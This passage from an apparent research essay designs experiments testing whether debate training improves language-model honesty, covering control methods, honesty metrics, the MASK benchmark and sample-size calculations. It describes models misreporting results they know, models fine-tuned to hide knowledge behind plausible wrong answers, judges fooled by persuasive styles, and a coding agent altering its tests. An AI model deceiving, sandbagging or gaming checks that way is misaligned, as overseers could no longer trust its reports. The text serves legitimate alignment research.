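One way round this is to compare the model's private reasoning with its final answer. If they give different numbers, the model has probably misreported its result. Ren and colleagues point out that this method doesn't suit every model, because developers may hide or censor the reasoning. Researchers who train their own model can read its reasoning, but the reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its answer.

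Another check is to train a copy of the model briefly on correct answers to other questions. A few hundred examples might teach the copy to answer as correctly as it can, but would not teach it much new maths. If the copy then solves problems that the original got wrong, the original could probably have solved them too. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model mainly learns from labels which task to do, which gives some reason to expect this check to work.

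### Five ways to train the same model

To find out what debate contributes, the experimenters would train five copies of the model on the same questions. Four of them would have the same frozen judge:

| Training method | What determines the proposer's reward | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The judge reads the solution alone | Debate's advantage came from slower training |
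| Uninformative critic | The judge also reads a text as long as a critique, with no real criticism in it | Any extra text, or any hint of doubt, would have helped the judge |
| Fixed critic | The judge also reads a critique from a prompted model | The critic has to learn along with the proposer |
| Trained critic | The judge also reads a critique from a model trained to win | A fixed critic would have done as well |
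| RLVR | An answer key | Arguing taught something that correct rewards alone do not |

Only certain results would rule out each explanation. For example, if debate and RLAIF perform equally well at the same learning rate, slower training remains a likely explanation for debate's advantage.

All five methods should use the same learning rate and train on the same number of proposer samples. In the Google DeepMind runs, about half of each debate batch trained the critic, so matching the number of proposer samples requires doubling the debate batches or halving the others. Doubling makes debate use more compute, so a developer with a fixed budget would also want a comparison at equal compute. If debate is unstable at the usual learning rate, all five methods should run at a lower one.

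The uninformative critic is the hardest to design. Its critiques could be real ones with every specific claim about the solution removed, leaving the general warnings and the confident tone. These would work better than critiques of unrelated problems, which the judge might ignore as obviously irrelevant. The MATS critics came close to writing such text on their own when they called every solution incomplete. If proposers learned as much from these empty warnings as from real critiques, the content of the critiques would not explain debate's benefit.

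An extra run that gives the critic its own weights would separate the critic's effect on the verdicts from the effect of the proposer's practice at finding faults. Kenton and colleagues note that separate weights would double the memory needed, which may be why experimenters avoid them.

The experimenters also have to decide when in training to measure accuracy. They could choose each method's best checkpoint on half of the test questions and report its accuracy on the other half, so that a checkpoint that scored well by chance doesn't inflate the result. They should report the final checkpoint's accuracy as well.

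### Does the reward favour the truth?

If none of the five methods improved honesty, the experimenters would want to know whether the reward had failed to favour honest answers or the model had failed to respond to it. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure the reward's side of this. They tell a model to argue for the true answer, then separately for a false one, and record how much probability the judge gives to the answer the model is defending. The agent score difference is

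$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

If the judge believes the truthful argument with probability 0.8 and the false one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to evaluate a training method. They imagine a judge that believes whatever the model tells it. Since current models usually choose the correct answer on easy questions, this judge would be very accurate while exercising no oversight. But its agent score difference would be zero, because it would believe a lie just as readily.

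In a trial on 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o mini as judge, debate gave a stronger incentive to be truthful than any of the alternatives. One alternative, a single unopposed argument, stood in for ordinary training on a judge's feedback. It gave no stronger incentive than a judge who heard no argument. With so few questions, the trial is best read as a demonstration of the measure.

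An incentive doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model the share of truthful answers as

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{ASD}/\beta}}$$

where a smaller β means that the model responds more strongly to reward. With a difference of 0.29, the model would answer truthfully 57% of the time if β is 1, and 95% of the time if β is 0.1. The same reward could therefore leave a model almost indifferent to the truth or make it nearly always truthful.

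Experimenters could measure the difference at several points in each training run. A positive difference with no rise in *h* would suggest that the incentive existed but the model wasn't learning from it. A shrinking difference would suggest that the judge was getting easier to fool. But in these measurements the model lies because it is prompted to, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well current models imitate dishonesty. A model that had learned through training to lie might do it more convincingly.

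### Asking with and without the debate prompt

The experimenters would test each trained model under the debate prompt, then under an ordinary prompt that mentions no judge or opponent. They can express how much of the improvement carries over as a ratio:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{\text{gain under the ordinary prompt}}{\text{gain under the debate prompt}}$$

Each gain is the accuracy after training minus the accuracy before it, under the same prompt. Here is an example with made-up accuracies:

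| Training method | Debate prompt | Ordinary prompt | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 66% → 72% | 67% → 70% | 0.50 |
| Trained critic | 66% → 74% | 67% → 73% | 0.75 |

A ratio near zero would mean that the model does better only when it expects someone to check its answer. That improvement would be of little use to a developer who won't run debates. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if the model stops putting effort into persuading a judge.

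Even with 7,500 questions for each accuracy figure, a ratio of 0.75 would have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.23, so the experimenters could not reliably distinguish it from 0.50. Defining the gain as debate's lead over RLAIF instead would make the margin more than five times as wide, because the denominator would be only two points.

High transfer doesn't establish honesty either, because mathematical skill should also carry over to an ordinary prompt. The experimenters should therefore calculate the ratio for *h* as well as for accuracy. If accuracy transfers but truthful reporting doesn't, debate training has improved the model's maths in both settings but its honesty only in debates.

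The most demanding test uses tasks that the model has never debated. After training on maths debates, the model could answer science questions and then report on its own work, such as whether a program it wrote passed its tests. Better science answers might still come from more careful reasoning, but if the model reported a larger share of its programs' failures, that would be harder to attribute to skill.

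### What an honesty benchmark would add

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. It pairs each fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%, with a prompt in which telling the truth conflicts with another aim. The prompt might request a press statement, for example. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is correct. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth.

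Across 27 models, the accuracy score rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score tended to fall (−0.60). Among the models listed, the share of prompts that drew a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern still matters for the design, because an honesty score that simply followed capability could not be used to distinguish *k* from *h*.

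*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six types of prompt in MASK, and two resemble the behaviour that debate rewards. In "doubling down", the model has already produced a falsehood and can correct or defend it. A proposer trained to write rebuttals gets plenty of practice defending its first answer. In "fabricated statistics", the model can invent or alter figures, much as the Google DeepMind critics invented quotations. If debate training spreads dishonesty from the debate roles to ordinary answers, the dishonesty might appear in these two types first, so experimenters should report each type separately.

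In another type, "situation-provided facts", experimenters don't have to find out what the model believes, because the prompt privately gives it the relevant facts. The prompt also encourages the model to give the user a different account.

The overall MASK score can change even when a model's honesty doesn't. Ren and colleagues define it as one minus the share of all examples in which the model lies, so a model doesn't lose points for having no belief or avoiding the question. Suppose a model has beliefs about 70% of the facts and lies about 40% of those, for a score of 72%. If training gives it beliefs about 80% of the facts and it still lies about 40% of those, its score drops to 68% although it is no less honest. A model could also raise its score by learning to evade questions, without making any more honest statements. Experimenters should therefore also report how often the model lies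 when it has a belief, and how often it evades.

MASK also leaves out lies of omission, so a model that describes its research plan accurately but never mentions the plan's fatal flaw would pass. And its prompts put the model under pressure from a user or an employer, whereas a debater misleads the judge because training has rewarded doing so. These two kinds of dishonesty may be only weakly connected, so an unchanged MASK score would not prove that debate training had not affected the model's honesty.

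A positive control would make such a null result more informative. Ren and colleagues improved honesty somewhat by intervening directly in a model's internal representations. If that intervention raised the trained model's score and debate training did not, the experimenters would at least know that the test could detect an improvement.

### Models that have learned to misreport

Kenton and colleagues told their proposer to give wrong answers, and training soon made it ignore the instruction. As a harder test, they suggest using a model that has learned misaligned behaviour. They cite the 2024 "sleeper agents" work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained deceptive models that stayed deceptive through safety training.

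An experimenter could take a model that reliably solves certain problems in geometry and number theory, record its correct answers, and then fine-tune it to give plausible wrong answers to both kinds of problem. The recorded answers would largely establish what the model knew beforehand, but the experimenter would still have to check that fine-tuning hid the knowledge and didn't destroy it. If a few true answers to other number theory problems are enough to bring the correct answers back, the knowledge was probably still there.

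They would then hold debates about geometry only. If truthful answers returned in geometry but not in number theory, the model would have learned to stop misreporting only on the topic where misreporting lowered its reward. If they returned in both topics under an ordinary prompt, the model must have changed in some way more general than a topic-specific correction. They should also train the same misreporting model with RLAIF and RLVR, since any training that rewards correct answers might have this effect. In the prompted version, the Google DeepMind proposer recovered even without an opponent.

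The model can recover only if it sometimes tells the truth during training. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each problem and learns by comparing them. If it answers truthfully once in a hundred attempts, about 8% of the groups of eight will contain a truthful answer for the judge to reward. If it does so once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% will. A model that lies very consistently could therefore finish training without learning that honesty is rewarded. Buhl and colleagues' safety case depends on ruling out that a model does this deliberately.

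An even harder version uses a model that misreports only under ordinary prompts. It already tells the truth under the debate prompt, so the debates never penalise its lies, and its measured proposal accuracy is very high throughout. A drop in misreporting under ordinary prompts would be strong evidence that honesty had generalised beyond the debates. If misreporting didn't drop, the developers could try removing the warning about a judge and a critic from the proposer's prompt in some training debates. The critic could still attack the proposer's answers in those debates.

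### Tasks without an answer key

For tasks that no program can score, Kenton and colleagues propose using the verdicts of a stronger, held-out judge in place of ground truth. How misleading these verdicts are depends on whether the judge makes the same errors for every training method.

Suppose the held-out judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If these rates are the same for all the models it scores, each point of real accuracy changes the judge's score by 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 points, so a true gain of two points shows up as 1.7. The comparison is somewhat less sensitive but still shows which method is more accurate.

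Now suppose one training method teaches the model a style that persuades the held-out judge to accept 20% of wrong answers. If 26% of the model's answers are wrong, its score rises by 2.6 points even though its answers are no more accurate. That gain is larger than debate's lead over RLAIF at Google DeepMind. Liu and colleagues showed that this is a real risk when they found that models trained against small judges learned tricks that also worked on larger ones.

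The experimenters can look for this on maths problems, where they have an answer key. They would give the held-out judge solutions from all five trained models and measure what share of each model's wrong answers it accepts. If the rates differ, the judge's verdicts on other tasks aren't a fair comparison of the models. Equal rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive or flattering arguments harder to resist where no objective answer exists. Choosing a judge from a different developer would also be sensible, because models with similar architectures and training data, like Kenton and colleagues' judge and debaters, may share blind spots.

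Experimenters could also plant a fact in a task that has no answer key. For example, they could give the model logs from an experiment in which three of ten runs failed and ask for a summary. Nobody can say exactly how good the summary is, but a reader can easily check whether it mentions the failures. This would measure *h* clearly on an open-ended task and would capture the omissions that MASK doesn't cover. But planted facts are easy to find, and the flaws a developer most wants to hear about may be ones that only the model has noticed.

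### How many questions and how many runs

A two-point difference in accuracy takes a large test to detect. If two models answer separate sets of *n* questions with true accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number needed per training method is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With accuracies of 73% and 75%, *n* is about 7,500.

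Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. If exactly one of the models is right on 15% of questions, about 2,900 questions are enough. Sampling several answers to each question also helps a little, but it can't replace new questions.

Measuring truthful reporting directly can take even fewer questions. In the example at the start of this section, a two-point rise in accuracy corresponds to a rise in *h* from 90% to about 93%. Detecting that rise takes about 1,350 questions whose answers the model knows, or about 1,900 in all if it knows 70% of them.

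That estimate assumes the experimenters classify every answer correctly. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their automatic method for identifying lies agreed with the manual labels 86.4% of the time. If the method misclassified lies and honest answers at the same rate, the measured difference would shrink by more than a quarter, and the number of known questions needed would rise from about 1,350 to about 5,200. MASK has 1,000 public examples and 500 held-out ones. If a model lied on 40% of the public examples, an unpaired comparison could reliably detect only changes of about six percentage points or more.

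Testing on more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Two runs of the same method can end at different accuracies because of their random seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, detecting a two-point difference takes about four runs per method, even with unlimited questions. It takes five or six if the experimenters estimate that standard deviation from the same runs. With a standard deviation of two points, it takes about 16 runs per method. Google DeepMind's main comparison had at most four.

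Running each of the five methods five times would take 25 training runs. This is affordable at the roughly $250 per run that the MATS team paid, though the runs would have to be longer than theirs to show whether accuracy lasts. A laboratory would find 25 runs of a frontier model much harder to justify. It would be reasonable to test all five methods on a small open model first, then repeat only RLAIF and debate at matched learning rates on a larger one.

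### Is honesty the right target?

In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues write that they want debate to reduce supervision mistakes, in which training rewards behaviour that it should have penalised. They don't see debate's main benefit as the chance to train on datasets designed to improve honesty or prevent deception. Their example of such a mistake is a coding agent that finds a flaw in its environment and alters the tests its program has to pass. If training rewards such shortcuts often enough, the model may come to act as if the ends justify the means in general.

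On this view, experimenters should track how often wrong answers earn reward. In the earlier example, 12% of the answers the careful judge accepted were wrong, compared with 24% for the fooled judge. Halving that share would count as a success even if the model never saw a question about honesty.

This is a good argument against building debate training around honesty datasets, but researchers still need to measure honesty to check whether fewer supervision mistakes lead to a better-behaved model, as expected. Kenton and colleagues list scheming, sycophancy and deception among the behaviours that future work should connect to debate training.

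The RLVR run would help test their explanation. The answer key for a maths problem is almost always right about the final answer. If rewarding mistakes makes a model less honest elsewhere, RLVR should therefore protect honesty at least as well as debate. If the debate-trained model turned out more honest than the RLVR-trained one, the more likely cause would be practice at arguing, as Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018.

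How much readers should conclude from such a result depends partly on how hard they expect the problem to become. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects current human institutions to be incapable of superalignment, the task of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement. A reader who shares Yudkowsky's view could accept that these experiments showed a clear gain in honesty and still doubt that it would last in a model that could tell when it was being tested.

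Irving doesn't expect developers to rely on debate alone. He told the interviewer Tom Reed that he thinks the leading companies' plans combine character training, which tries to give a model certain traits, with scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. If character training makes a model honest, debate may only need to preserve that honesty. The experimenters could test this by applying each of the five methods to a copy of a model that has already had character training and comparing how much honesty each copy loses.
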